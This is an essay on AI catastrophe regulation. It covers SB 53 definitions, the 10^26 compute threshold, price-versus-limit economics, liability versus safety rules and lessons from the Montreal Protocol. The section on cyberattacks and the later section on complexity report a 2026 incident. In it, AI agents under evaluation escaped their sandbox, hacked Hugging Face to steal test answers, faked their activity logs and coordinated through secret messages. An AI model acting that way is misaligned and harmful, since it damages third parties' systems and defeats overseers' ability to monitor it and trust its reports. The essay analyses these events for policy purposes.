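Officials in California, New York and Brussels defined the outcome and the path to it, but left the warning sign and the point of action mostly to the companies. This is somewhat Hayekian, since it leaves technical detail to the people closest to it. But it also means that the law contains only about half of a defined failure mode, and the rest depends on company procedures that may not last. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary on one of Anthropic's 2026 models, judged that the company had put the model at the right safety level, but that its process for deciding was "breaking down" and was not on track to give reliable answers about the next generation.

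The American figures are also low for a catastrophe. For a $1 billion disaster, the statutory minimum, cutting the probability by one percentage point is worth $10 million. That could justify some paperwork but not a cap on training. The scope reply is strongest for disasters that threaten almost everyone, and no legislature has yet defined those separately.

### Three cases

Help with a biological weapon comes closest to the smallpox standard. Investigators can count the victims. Experts know the path in outline, because several states ran weapons programmes in the twentieth century and any attacker has to obtain a pathogen, grow it and release it. Testers can also measure the warning sign, at least in principle. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate a core sequence of steps in an attack, some with a model's help and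 some without, and testers measure how much more often those with the model succeed. Developers name in advance the capabilities they would consider intolerable without safeguards.

Such trials give noisy results. Suppose that 2 of 40 novices succeed without the model and 6 of 40 succeed with it. The success rate has tripled from 5% to 15%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +23 percentage points, so the testers cannot rule out that the model made no difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size, they would need about 140 people in each group, and they would need to finish the trial before the next model came out.

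Testers also need a baseline, because SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. They have to measure what the model adds to a search engine and a library. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer show that the model was below the threshold, though it had not established that the model had crossed it. This is a sensible way to decide when to act if measurement is poor, but it relies heavily on the company's willingness to resolve doubts against its own product. The risk is no longer purely hypothetical, since California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites several apparent attempts by individuals to create bioweapons with AI products.

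The ability to carry out an autonomous cyberattack is easier to test for but harder to separate from legitimate uses. Testers can build a network and see whether a model breaks into it, but defenders need the same skill. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave selected organisations early access so they could find and repair flaws in critical software. A ban on the capability would also have prevented those repairs. A workable rule for this risk has to address who can use the model and how securely the developer contains it.

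In July 2026, OpenAI unintentionally tested California's definition while running a cybersecurity evaluation on two models with their usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off. The models found an unknown flaw in the software connecting the test environment to the internet and used it to get out. They then broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. The California Assembly paper quotes a count of 17,600 hacking actions in four days.

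The models had attacked a company's computers without supervision and had evaded their developer's control, so the incident followed two of the three paths in SB 53. But the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that a state official told legislators it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law generally requires death, injury or very large damage before an event counts as a critical safety incident. The one exception is for a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, so one could argue that the exception applied, but "materially increased" is vague enough to support either view. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin,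 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Legislators described the danger quite well ten months before it happened, so I would not read this as evidence that they failed to foresee it. But they set the threshold so high that an event of exactly the kind they described did not oblige anyone to act.

Gradual loss of human control over institutions is the hardest of the three cases to specify. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on people's work and consent. If AI takes over more of the work, that dependence weakens, and institutions could drift away from human interests without any AI system rebelling or any official noticing a turning point.

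Every part of the definition is hard to apply when control passes to an AI system gradually. If an AI system drafts each decision in a benefits office and an official signs it, the official keeps full legal authority, so it is hard to name the day on which control passed to the system. Control passes through thousands of separate decisions to delegate, most of them sensible. An auditor could count how often officials overrule the system, but a fall from 10% to 1% might mean either that the drafts have improved or that officials have stopped reading them. SB 53 does not cover this case because it requires a single incident. The EU code's definition of loss of control concerns people's ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, but an office can lose control of its own decisions while it is still able to shut the model down.

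Legislators have responded by focusing on one part of the process that looks easier to define. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model can design its own successor without human input. A revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, adds a category of catastrophic risk for it, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

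Taken literally, "without human input" would exempt a company that kept one employee to approve each step. A better definition would use a scale, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These are plausible warning signs for one company's research. They have little bearing on the benefits office, and nobody has shown at what value of any of them people lose control.

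### The 10<sup>26</sup> line

A law that defines a catastrophe well still needs a rule about which developers to watch. SB 53 covers only "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Training compute serves as a proxy for danger because developers can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can estimate the danger itself.

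For a standard language model, the number of operations in the first and usually largest stage of training is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (adjustable values) that the model uses for each fragment of text and D is the number of fragments in the training data. With 400 billion parameters and 30 trillion fragments, C is 7.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is under the line. Suppose the developer then spends another 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on reinforcement learning, which trains the model by rewarding good results. SB 53 adds later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to the original run. The total is 1.07 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so the law covers the model, although neither stage would have crossed the line alone.

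This way of counting matters for a disclosure that Anthropic's chief science officer made in December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the company's figures on how well its models predict text. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the same piece also discloses that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train.

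*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification on Twitter that Kaplan's figure includes training after the first stage. Most of the year's Claude models therefore appear to fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. If the figure had covered only the first stage, many of them might still have crossed the legal threshold once reinforcement learning was added.

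The law probably still covers Anthropic. Kaplan wrote "most", not all, and one reply to backslashN points out that the company's largest models may well have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. One model above that threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer. But the duties to publish a report on each new model and to notify the state of critical incidents apply only to frontier models. For smaller models, the statute only encourages incident reports. A new company that used equally efficient methods and never crossed the threshold would have no duties under the law.

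The count also depends on the developer's choice of number format, which has little connection to danger but can determine whether the law applies. SB 53 counts all integer and floating-point operations equally, whatever their precision. Older chips perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and according to the same LessWrong reply, Nvidia's newer Rubin chips perform 4.4 times as many. A cluster that could do 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a given time at 16 bits could therefore do about 10<sup>26</sup> at 8 bits on the older chips, or 2.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> on Rubin.

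Efficiency is a more lasting problem. If a capability takes C<sub>0</sub> operations today and methods improve by a factor g each year, the same capability will take

C<sub>0</sub> / g<sup>t</sup>

operations after t years. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears at 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> and g is 3. After one year it reaches California's line from above, and from then on developers can build it without the law noticing. It would take a little over five years to fall to 10<sup>24</sup>, the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. A lower limit buys time, then, at the price of forbidding many more harmless models in the meantime.

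Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI call this kind of failure "governance misspecification" in *The Governance Misspecification Problem* (2024). Lawmakers often have a purpose they cannot write directly into a rule, so they write a proxy. The rule is misspecified when the proxy fails to serve that purpose, because of careless drafting or changes in technology, and the rule becomes useless or harmful. The term comes from AI research, where a system trained on a badly chosen objective can score well on it while doing something its designers did not want.

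An older example is the American limit on exports of powerful computers to countries such as China and Russia, which in the 1990s was based on theoretical operations per second. Ordinary business machines kept overtaking the limit, so officials raised it for civilian buyers from 7,000 million operations per second in 1996 to 190,000 million in 2002. That proxy failed because it restricted harmless machines. A fixed training threshold has the opposite problem, since it will increasingly miss dangerous models.

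Lawmakers can plan to update their definitions. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year, with the first recommendations due by January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations poses systemic risk, but it lets companies argue otherwise and lets the Commission designate models below that threshold. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* is mostly favorable to SB 53 but suggests that the definition of a frontier model could be better. California's annual review covers the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in that definition, but that part of the law does not require officials to consider whether its list of three paths to catastrophe is still enough.

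It is hard to find a better proxy. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. This improves on counting operations because loss reflects better methods as well as more computing power. But it does not measure gains from reinforcement learning. Radar Digital gives Anthropic's figures for three versions of its Claude Sonnet model that had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which has safety risks of its own.

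Kaplan would instead combine tests of finished models' capabilities, tests of whether they can escape monitoring, and measures of how much AI contributes to building new AI. These track the danger more closely than compute does, but they lack compute's main attraction, which is that anyone can calculate it in advance. The tests are also becoming less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure.

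Hayek objected to choosing variables because they are measurable. In his Nobel lecture, "The Pretence of Knowledge" (1974), he complained that economists blamed unemployment on too little total demand largely because they had statistics for total demand. He thought the real cause was a mismatch between how demand was distributed across industries and how labour and other resources were, which nobody had the figures to measure. A legislator would make the same mistake by treating 10<sup>26</sup> operations as the point where danger begins, but not by using it to decide which companies to question first, since that requires only a rough connection between compute and danger.

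### Harms that no list foresees

The complexity objection is that the worst harms may arise from interactions that nobody has anticipated. The sociologist Charles Perrow made the classic case in *Normal Accidents* (1984), with the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island as a leading example. The accident combined several faults that were each minor. Pumps failed, and valves that maintenance workers had left shut blocked the backup water supply. A relief valve then stuck open, while a light on the control panel made it appear closed. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Perrow argued that some accidents of this sort are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and affect each other quickly, and that a list of single failures will not include them.

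AI systems increasingly fit that description. In the OpenAI incident, agents left secret messages for each other inside the company's systems. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. A test of one agent working alone would not have revealed a message board. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) recommends starting with mandatory transparency because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the resulting "evidence dilemma," in which governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act early but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

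Hayek made much the same objection about societies in his Nobel lecture. He argued that their behaviour depends on how a very large number of individuals are connected, and that no observer can collect all the relevant facts. He still thought that people who study complex systems can often make "pattern predictions", which state the general character of what will happen without the particulars.

Hayek used the example of a ball game between players of about equal skill. To predict the result, a spectator would need to know the state of every player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at each moment, which nobody can find out. But a spectator who knows the rules of various games will soon recognise which one they are playing, and what kinds of action to expect or rule out. Hayek insisted that such predictions are still scientific, because events can prove them wrong.

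Perrow used Three Mile Island as an example of an accident nobody could predict, but it also shows that people can prepare for a kind of accident without knowing exactly how it will happen. Nobody had foreseen that sequence of faults, including which valve would stick. But engineers had foreseen that a reactor might somehow lose its cooling water, and the thick containment building they had put around it kept most of the radioactive material inside. California's legislators were in a similar position in 2025. They could not have known that AI agents would break into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test, but they had listed unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of control as kinds of event to expect.

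Defenders of AI plans can take only limited comfort from this. In the same lecture, Hayek criticised the publicity around *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that used a computer model to warn of worldwide collapse, as a misuse of science's prestige. He is unlikely to have accepted every forecast of disaster that left out the details. A pattern prediction has to rule something out. The prediction that agents with strong hacking skills will sometimes break out of a poorly secured test does so, and it has now come true at more than one company. According to the California Assembly paper, Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The prediction that AI will erode human control over institutions is much harder to prove wrong, because almost any future would contain some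 evidence for it. A record of small escapes also does not establish that a large one would kill everybody, which needs a separate argument.

Pattern prediction therefore supports rules that work whatever the details turn out to be. One example is a requirement to isolate powerful models during tests, which does not depend on knowing which flaw a model might exploit to get out, or for what purpose. California's proposed shutdown protocols are another example. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can also check who is ordering dangerous sequences, which would hinder an attacker whether the advice came from an AI model or a textbook. As with a nuclear reactor's containment building, the designers of these rules need to know little more than the kind of event and roughly how large it could be.

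Hayek's lecture gives much less support to rules whose success depends on particulars. To set each step of Plan A's rising ceiling correctly, officials would need to know how much danger each increase brings, as well as what kind of danger to expect. A treaty that treats 10<sup>24</sup> operations as the true boundary between safe and unsafe models also depends on particulars, and the lecture offers no reason to think that anyone could find such a boundary. Its supporters would do better to defend the number as a margin of safety, set well below any level where they expect trouble, and to say how much they are willing to lose by setting it too low.

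## How much a regulator must know to set a limit

A government could slow AI development by capping the size of training runs or by taxing them. Officials may set either the cap or the tax at the wrong level, but the two mistakes do different kinds of damage. Economists worked out the difference for pollution in the 1970s and 1980s. Their results show what a regulator must know to set a workable limit.

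### A price or a limit

*Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), by the economist Martin Weitzman, compares two ways a regulator can get companies to supply something society needs, such as clean air. The regulator can order a fixed amount, or it can set a price per unit and let companies decide how much to supply. If the regulator knows every cost and benefit, both methods lead to the same result. Weitzman rejected the idea that setting a price requires less information, because finding the right price takes exactly the same facts as finding the right amount. He also pointed out that large companies could use internal prices to run their own divisions but almost never do.

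Setting a limit and setting a price can give different results when the regulator does not know what compliance will cost. Weitzman thought regulators usually don't know this, because costs can depend on local knowledge, and he cited Hayek in his explanation.

To compare a limit with a price, suppose the regulator uses its best guess to pick the amount of clean air at which one more unit should cost exactly what it is worth, and call that value m. Companies must supply the chosen amount under a limit, whereas under a price they receive m for each unit they supply.

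Suppose the last unit costs e more than the regulator expected. Under the limit, companies supply it anyway and bear the extra cost. Under the price, they cut back until the last unit costs m again. If each unit costs C″ more than the one before, they cut back by e/C″ units.

Companies save money by cutting back. The units they drop would have cost more than m, by e for the first and by nothing for the last, so the saving is m per unit plus e²/(2C″). But society loses units that were worth more than m, because clean air becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer. Let B″ be the change in the value of the next unit when the amount supplied rises by one. B″ is negative, since each extra unit matters less than the one before. The loss is m per unit plus −B″e²/(2C″²). The m terms cancel, and the net gain from having used a price is

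e²/(2C″) + B″e²/(2C″²) = e²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²).

If costs turn out lower than expected, companies supply too much instead of too little, and the algebra gives the same answer. Averaging over all the possible errors replaces e² with σ², the variance of the regulator's error about cost:

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²).

Δ is the advantage of the price over the limit, so the limit is better when Δ is negative. That happens when B″ is larger in absolute value than C″.

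If a regulator's estimate is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low, σ² = 4. With C″ = 1, companies facing a price will miss the intended amount by 2 units in either direction. If the value of clean air changes slowly, with B″ = −0.5, the miss saves 2 in costs and loses 1 in benefits, so Δ = 1 and the price is better. If the value changes quickly, with B″ = −5, the same miss still saves 2 in costs but loses 10 in benefits, so Δ = −8 and the limit is better.

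Harm that rises steeply near a threshold looks like the case with B″ = −5. In one of Weitzman's examples, slightly more pollution would make a river unfit for swimming. In another, an emergency rescue needs a certain number of flights. A government that offered airlines a price per flight would get its flights cheaply but might get too few, and the savings would not make up for leaving people unrescued.

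Near such a threshold, the less a regulator knows about companies' costs, the stronger the case for a limit. If the regulator's errors double in size, σ² rises from 4 to 16 and the limit's advantage grows from 8 to 32. This is a problem for anyone who cites Hayek against all limits, because companies' costs are the local knowledge that the regulator lacks here. Hayek's condition against controlling quantities makes sense for goods like tin, where a small shortfall does little harm.

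Ignorance about the benefits of precaution does not appear in the formula because it hurts both methods equally, unless costs and benefits move together, as they may well do with AI. If the next generation of models turns out more capable than anyone expected, giving it up will cost more and avert more danger. Companies that only had to pay a tax would then build the most when building was most dangerous. Weitzman corrects for this by subtracting from Δ the covariance of the errors in costs and benefits, divided by C″. With B″ = −0.5, a covariance of 1.5 lowers Δ from 1 to −0.5, which makes the limit better than the tax even though the harm rises gently.

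The limit's advantage also depends on the number of companies. A price automatically shifts more of the work to companies with low costs, while separate quotas for each company do not. With five companies, the limit's advantage of 8 shrinks to zero if their costs vary independently, but stays at 8 if their costs rise and fall together. Frontier developers buy similar chips and use similar methods, so their costs probably move together to a large extent.

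A government can get the same sorting under a fixed total of pollution by letting companies trade permits. Trading would not work for a cap on single training runs, because if the danger comes from the largest model, one company could buy enough permits to build it. A tax on large runs, combined with an absolute ceiling above them, suits AI better. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, notes that such combinations must do at least as well as a pure price or a pure limit, since each of those is a special case.

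Many governments are also making AI laws at once. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) shows that each jurisdiction can still use the sign of the original formula to choose the best method for itself, provided the jurisdictions' uncertainties are independent. But these choices may not be best for the world, and a country that bears only part of the harm will see a flatter benefit curve than the true one.

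### If nobody knows where the threshold is

Weitzman's regulator does not know what precaution will cost, but it does know roughly how much additional precaution is worth, how fast that value changes (B″), how fast costs rise and how large its own errors tend to be. Weitzman states in the 2018 paper that the regulator knows the structure of the uncertainty but not the outcome. Biologists can supply much of this knowledge for a river. Nobody has measured B″ for advanced AI, and people who call the harm steep usually assume they know where it starts.

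The assumption matters a lot. Suppose that a disaster will follow if any training run exceeds a certain size, and that the critical size is equally likely to lie anywhere between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>28</sup> operations on a logarithmic scale. The actual harm jumps at the critical size, but each tenfold increase in training within that range adds the same 25 percentage points to the probability of disaster, so the *expected* harm rises steadily. If precaution is measured in tenfold steps, B″ is zero. With σ² = 4 and C″ = 1, Δ is then 2, and a price works better than a limit. A regulator who knows the critical size to within a factor of two still faces a steep curve and has a good reason to set a limit, but that reason disappears when the uncertainty spans a factor of ten thousand, as it does here.

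The regulator would still have to set the tax. It should equal the expected harm from each tenfold step, which is a quarter of the loss. For Ball's $5 trillion cyberattack, that is $1.25 trillion, more than his $800 billion company is worth. For the death of everyone, counted as before at $1 million a life, it is $2,000 trillion. No company could pay these taxes, so they would in effect be bans.

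These figures assume that a critical size exists somewhere in the range. If the chance of that is only 1%, the tax falls to $12.5 billion a step for the cyberattack, which a large developer might pay, and to $20 trillion a step for extinction, which no developer could pay. So a limit can still be justified for the worst disasters when the threshold is unknown, but the reason is then the size of the loss rather than the shape of the curve.

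In *Rules for Robots*, an AI policy framework from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, Broughel warns against "Pascal's mugging", which means letting a tiny chance of an enormous loss settle every question. That warning holds if the chance of a critical size is one in a hundred million, because the extinction tax then drops to $20 million a step and a ban would be absurd. But at 1%, the loss is still large enough to justify a ban. The two sides therefore disagree about a probability that neither can measure.

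An unknown threshold also makes agreement harder. In 2012, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this with a laboratory game in which groups of ten people could avoid a shared loss by contributing enough money between them. Groups usually raised the required total when they knew it, but usually fell short when they knew only a range, because each member could hope that a smaller total would be enough. Countries negotiating a cap on AI would be in a similar position, so a treaty may need a definite number even if nobody can show that it is right.

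The models that companies have already trained have not caused a catastrophe, which is evidence that the critical size, if there is one, is larger than any of these models. A regulator therefore needs less theory to justify a cap near the size of today's largest models than one far below it. This evidence weakens as training methods improve, and it is of little use for judging harms that develop slowly.

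### Courts or safety rules

A government can also wait for harm to happen and make the company pay. This is the common-law approach that Dickinson prefers, and it spares officials from having to estimate the harm in advance. Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four things that decide whether it works better than a safety rule:

- whether companies or officials know more about the risk
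- whether the company could pay for the harm in full
- whether anyone would sue
- how much each system costs to run

A year earlier Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, had put the first three into a formal model. A company that faces only liability chooses its spending on care, x, to make

x + p(x) × s × min(h, y)

as small as possible. Here p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as the company takes more care, s is the chance that someone sues successfully, h is the harm and y is the company's assets. Society would want the company to minimise x + p(x) × h. The two goals coincide only if suits are certain and the company can pay in full.

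Shavell's regulator has the opposite weakness, because it cannot tell dangerous companies from fairly safe ones and so has to require the same care from all of them. The safer companies then spend too much on care and the more dangerous ones too little. This is a small version of Hayek's objection, and in the model it is serious only when companies differ greatly, since a uniform rule wastes hardly anything when they are alike.

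In Shavell's numerical example, an accident could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and only the injurer knows how much. The best uniform rule, used alone, requires $86.12 of care.

| Injurer's assets | Chance of a suit | Better if used alone | Best required care if both are used |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

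The rule can be lax when liability works fairly well, because the threat of a suit makes the more dangerous parties do more than the rule requires. But liability adds nothing to the rule when injurers can pay for only 60% of the harm from the worst accident and half of them escape suit.

An AI catastrophe would be a much worse case than the one in the bottom row. Suppose Ball's company has an even chance of facing a successful suit. It then expects to pay $400 billion, or 8% of the $5 trillion of harm. A precaution that costs $1 billion and cuts the probability of the attack by a tenth of a percentage point would save society $5 billion on average, but it would save the company only $400 million, so the company would not buy it.

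A 50% chance of a suit may be too high an estimate. Investigators who trace an engineered virus to a person might never learn which AI model, if any, had helped. Shavell mentions harms that are hard to trace, take years to appear or are spread thinly over many people. The gradual loss of human control over institutions could have all three features. No one could sue after a disaster that killed everyone.

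Liability is normally cheaper to run than regulation, because courts act only after harm, while inspectors have to be paid every year. But *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) reports estimates that lawsuits cost at least a dollar for every dollar victims receive. Supervising a handful of frontier developers would cost little compared with the losses at stake.

The remaining factor is knowledge, where companies have the stronger claim because they know their own models and an official writing one rule for all of them does not. But officials may know things that companies don't, such as what the intelligence services have learned about a terrorist group's search for a pathogen. In Shavell's model, if companies underestimate a risk and the authority has general knowledge about it, a rule can correct their mistake but liability cannot.

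Shavell's conditions therefore favour a safety rule for disasters whose damage would exceed any company's assets, even if the company knows more than the regulator. They favour the courts for most of the everyday harms that Dickinson discusses.

Shavell lists other remedies for injurers who cannot pay: criminal penalties, minimum asset requirements and liability for parties with some control over the injurer. Compulsory insurance would have a similar aim, but it can preserve the incentive to take care only if insurers can observe how careful each customer is and set premiums accordingly. The insurer would have to make the risk estimate that the regulator found too hard, and no insurer could cover human extinction.

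### Method, outcome or management

A regulator that has decided to make a safety rule must still choose what it will require. It could prescribe a method, such as removing papers on dangerous pathogens from training data. It could instead limit an outcome, such as how much a model's help increases novices' success rate at making a weapon. Or it could tell each company to assess its own risks and write a plan for controlling them.

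Officials need the most technical knowledge to set a method rule, because they have to know that the method works and that nothing cheaper would work as well. An outcome rule lets companies find the cheapest method, but officials must decide what result to accept and be able to measure it. A management rule requires the least knowledge at first, because officials only have to judge whether a company's plan is adequate, although that is difficult if the company knows far more than they do.

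Prescribing methods can make sense when they are easier to check than outcomes, even though this ranking suggests that an ignorant regulator should avoid it. Weitzman gives the example of an open-pit mine that pollutes nearby streams. Inspectors can hardly measure what seeps into the ground, but they can easily check whether the mine has installed a particular anti-pollution technology. AI catastrophes are even harder to measure than the seepage, because they have never occurred. A rule requiring developers to disconnect a model from the internet during dangerous tests is crude, but an inspector can verify compliance in an afternoon.

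*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes how China has dealt with measurement. A technical standard there requires developers to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. Anyone can check compliance, but a model could pass and still be dangerous in a way that none of the questions cover. Hadfield and Clark also note that the standard's effect on the quality and cost of AI systems is unknown.

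ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard for AI, is at the other extreme. It calls for businesses to adopt AI objectives such as fairness, assess impacts and keep records. Hadfield and Clark point out that it leaves all the technical detail to the business. They see two problems in current AI rules: governments cannot write technical requirements fast enough, and when governments leave the job to industry bodies, private engineers end up making choices about values that voters should control.

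The second problem is smaller for catastrophes than for most AI policy. Hadfield and Clark point out that the Franklin Institute, a private body, wrote safety standards for steam boilers in 1836 after explosions on riverboats. They see no great need for democratic oversight there, since everyone agrees that boilers should not explode. Discrimination by hiring software is different, because people disagree about what is fair. A standard that bars AI from helping with biological weapons is much more like the boiler standards, at least until it begins to block legitimate medical research.

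Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, and Clark, of Anthropic, propose a market in private regulation to solve both problems. Like independent verification organisations, the private regulators would hold government licences and work towards outcomes that officials set. They could be companies or nonprofits, and every AI developer would have to hire one but could switch to another. They would compete on cost and convenience, and would invent their own tests and monitoring tools. The government would audit their results and could revoke the licence of any regulator that was too lenient with its customers.

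For biological weapons, the initial licensing criterion might be high confidence that the best available attacks on a model would not help non-state groups produce the most dangerous biological agents. A panel of experts would decide what counts as high confidence and tighten the criterion as it learned more.

A market of this kind still needs expert officials, because someone in government has to tell good private regulators from bad ones. With self-driving cars, officials could compare accident rates. For a catastrophe that has not happened, they would have to judge the quality of the tests, which takes nearly as much expertise as designing them. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need more technical staff. They cite as warnings the agencies that rated mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis and the weak federal oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes.

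The small number of frontier developers is also a problem. Hadfield and Clark imagine a government supervising five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand companies, and concede that competition among regulators would be hard to sustain with only two or three companies to regulate. If there are five or ten frontier developers, losing one customer might cut a private regulator's income by a fifth, so the regulator would be under strong pressure to keep that customer happy.

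### Companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the companies that build the most powerful AI rather than the models or their uses. The rules might, for example, apply to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI.

They give several reasons besides the weaknesses of compute thresholds. A rule that applied only to models with known dangerous abilities would reward companies for not looking for those abilities. Some of the worst risks also come from a company's practices rather than from a particular model. For example, a company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or to notice that an employee was sabotaging its safety systems.

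Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI company is more like a bank than a drug maker. What a drug maker does after a pill leaves the factory does not usually make the pill more dangerous, so regulators can approve the pill as a product. A bank's failings can turn a safe investment into a risky one overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. An AI company could report at regular intervals on what its systems can do, and nobody would have to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one.

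This requires little knowledge. An official can find a company's spending in its accounts without a theory of where danger begins. A mistake in the figure also does limited damage. If $1 billion is too low, a few harmless companies will have to write reports. In Weitzman's terms, the curve is flat around the number officials must choose, which is seldom true of a cap on training.

The drawback of this modest approach is that it determines only which companies to watch. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what those companies would have to do, which could range from publishing information to undergoing inspections like those at nuclear power stations. They also admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to companies well behind the frontier. A developer that could build a dangerous model for $50 million would escape the $1 billion test.

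### The Montreal Protocol

When governments negotiated limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1987, the harm crossed every border, only companies understood the costs, and the science was not yet settled. CFCs were used in refrigerators, insulating foam, spray cans and electronics factories. Chemists had argued since 1974 that they would destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Research flights were still collecting the evidence that would link that loss to chlorine from CFCs when diplomats signed the Montreal Protocol that September.

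The Montreal Protocol froze each rich country's consumption of the main CFCs at its 1986 level from 1989, then required cuts of 20% from 1993 and 50% from 1998. Developing countries with low consumption got ten more years to comply. The 50% figure was a compromise between the United States, which had wanted cuts of up to 95%, and European governments that had wanted little more than a freeze. No scientist had found a threshold at that level.

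Broughel borrows the phrase "Ready! Fire! Aim!" from William Reilly, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), to describe rules that governments make before they understand a problem. The 1987 treaty fits that description in some ways. Its first target, a 50% cut, was wrong because it would have let chlorine in the upper atmosphere keep rising.

The negotiators had prepared for this by requiring expert panels to review the evidence at least every four years. A two-thirds majority, if it represented at least half of the world's consumption, could then tighten the cuts for everyone without a new treaty. While Reilly ran the EPA, governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved the deadline up to 1996.

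Weitzman's formula does not explain this success very well. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so the damage depends on the stock built up over many years, and one year's emissions add little to that stock. Weitzman observes that for carbon dioxide this makes the benefit curve very flat over any realistic regulatory period, which favours a tax. The same reasoning applies to CFCs. But once governments aimed for zero, the choice between a limit and a high enough tax mattered much less. The United States used both, giving producers tradable allowances and taxing CFCs from 1990.

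The EPA estimated at the time that the treaty would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits and cost it about $21 billion. The costs could have been a hundred times higher than estimated without changing the decision.

The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol did not need to know how a furniture maker would produce foam without CFCs. The treaty limited each country's production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by how much it damages ozone, and left governments and companies to find the cheapest cuts. Much of what they found was local knowledge. For example, electronics manufacturers had used a CFC solvent to clean circuit boards, and engineers discovered that many boards did not need cleaning if they were soldered differently. The Canadian company Nortel reported spending about $1 million on the change and saving about $4 million.

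The treaty's technical panels helped spread such discoveries. Separate committees covered refrigeration, foams, solvents and other uses, and many of their members worked for companies that made or used the chemicals. Edward Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that these committees were central to the treaty's success. Industry experts joined partly because they could learn from each other how to solve their companies' problems, and governments learned from their reports how fast each use could end.

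The cost of cutting CFCs fell below the forecasts. In 1988 the EPA expected that cutting them by half over ten years would cost about $3.55 per kilogram. By 1993 it put the cost of eliminating them entirely by 1996 at about $2.20, which was still an estimate but was made when much of the work was already under way. The limit gave companies a reason to look for savings they had overlooked for years. Cases like this qualify Kirzner's argument that regulation stifles discoveries nobody can foresee.

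Exemptions went less smoothly. From 1992, a government could ask to keep using a banned chemical if the use was necessary for health or safety, or critical to society, and had no feasible alternative. Asthma inhalers qualified for years. The exemption process still worked because there were few such uses and doctors could describe them clearly.

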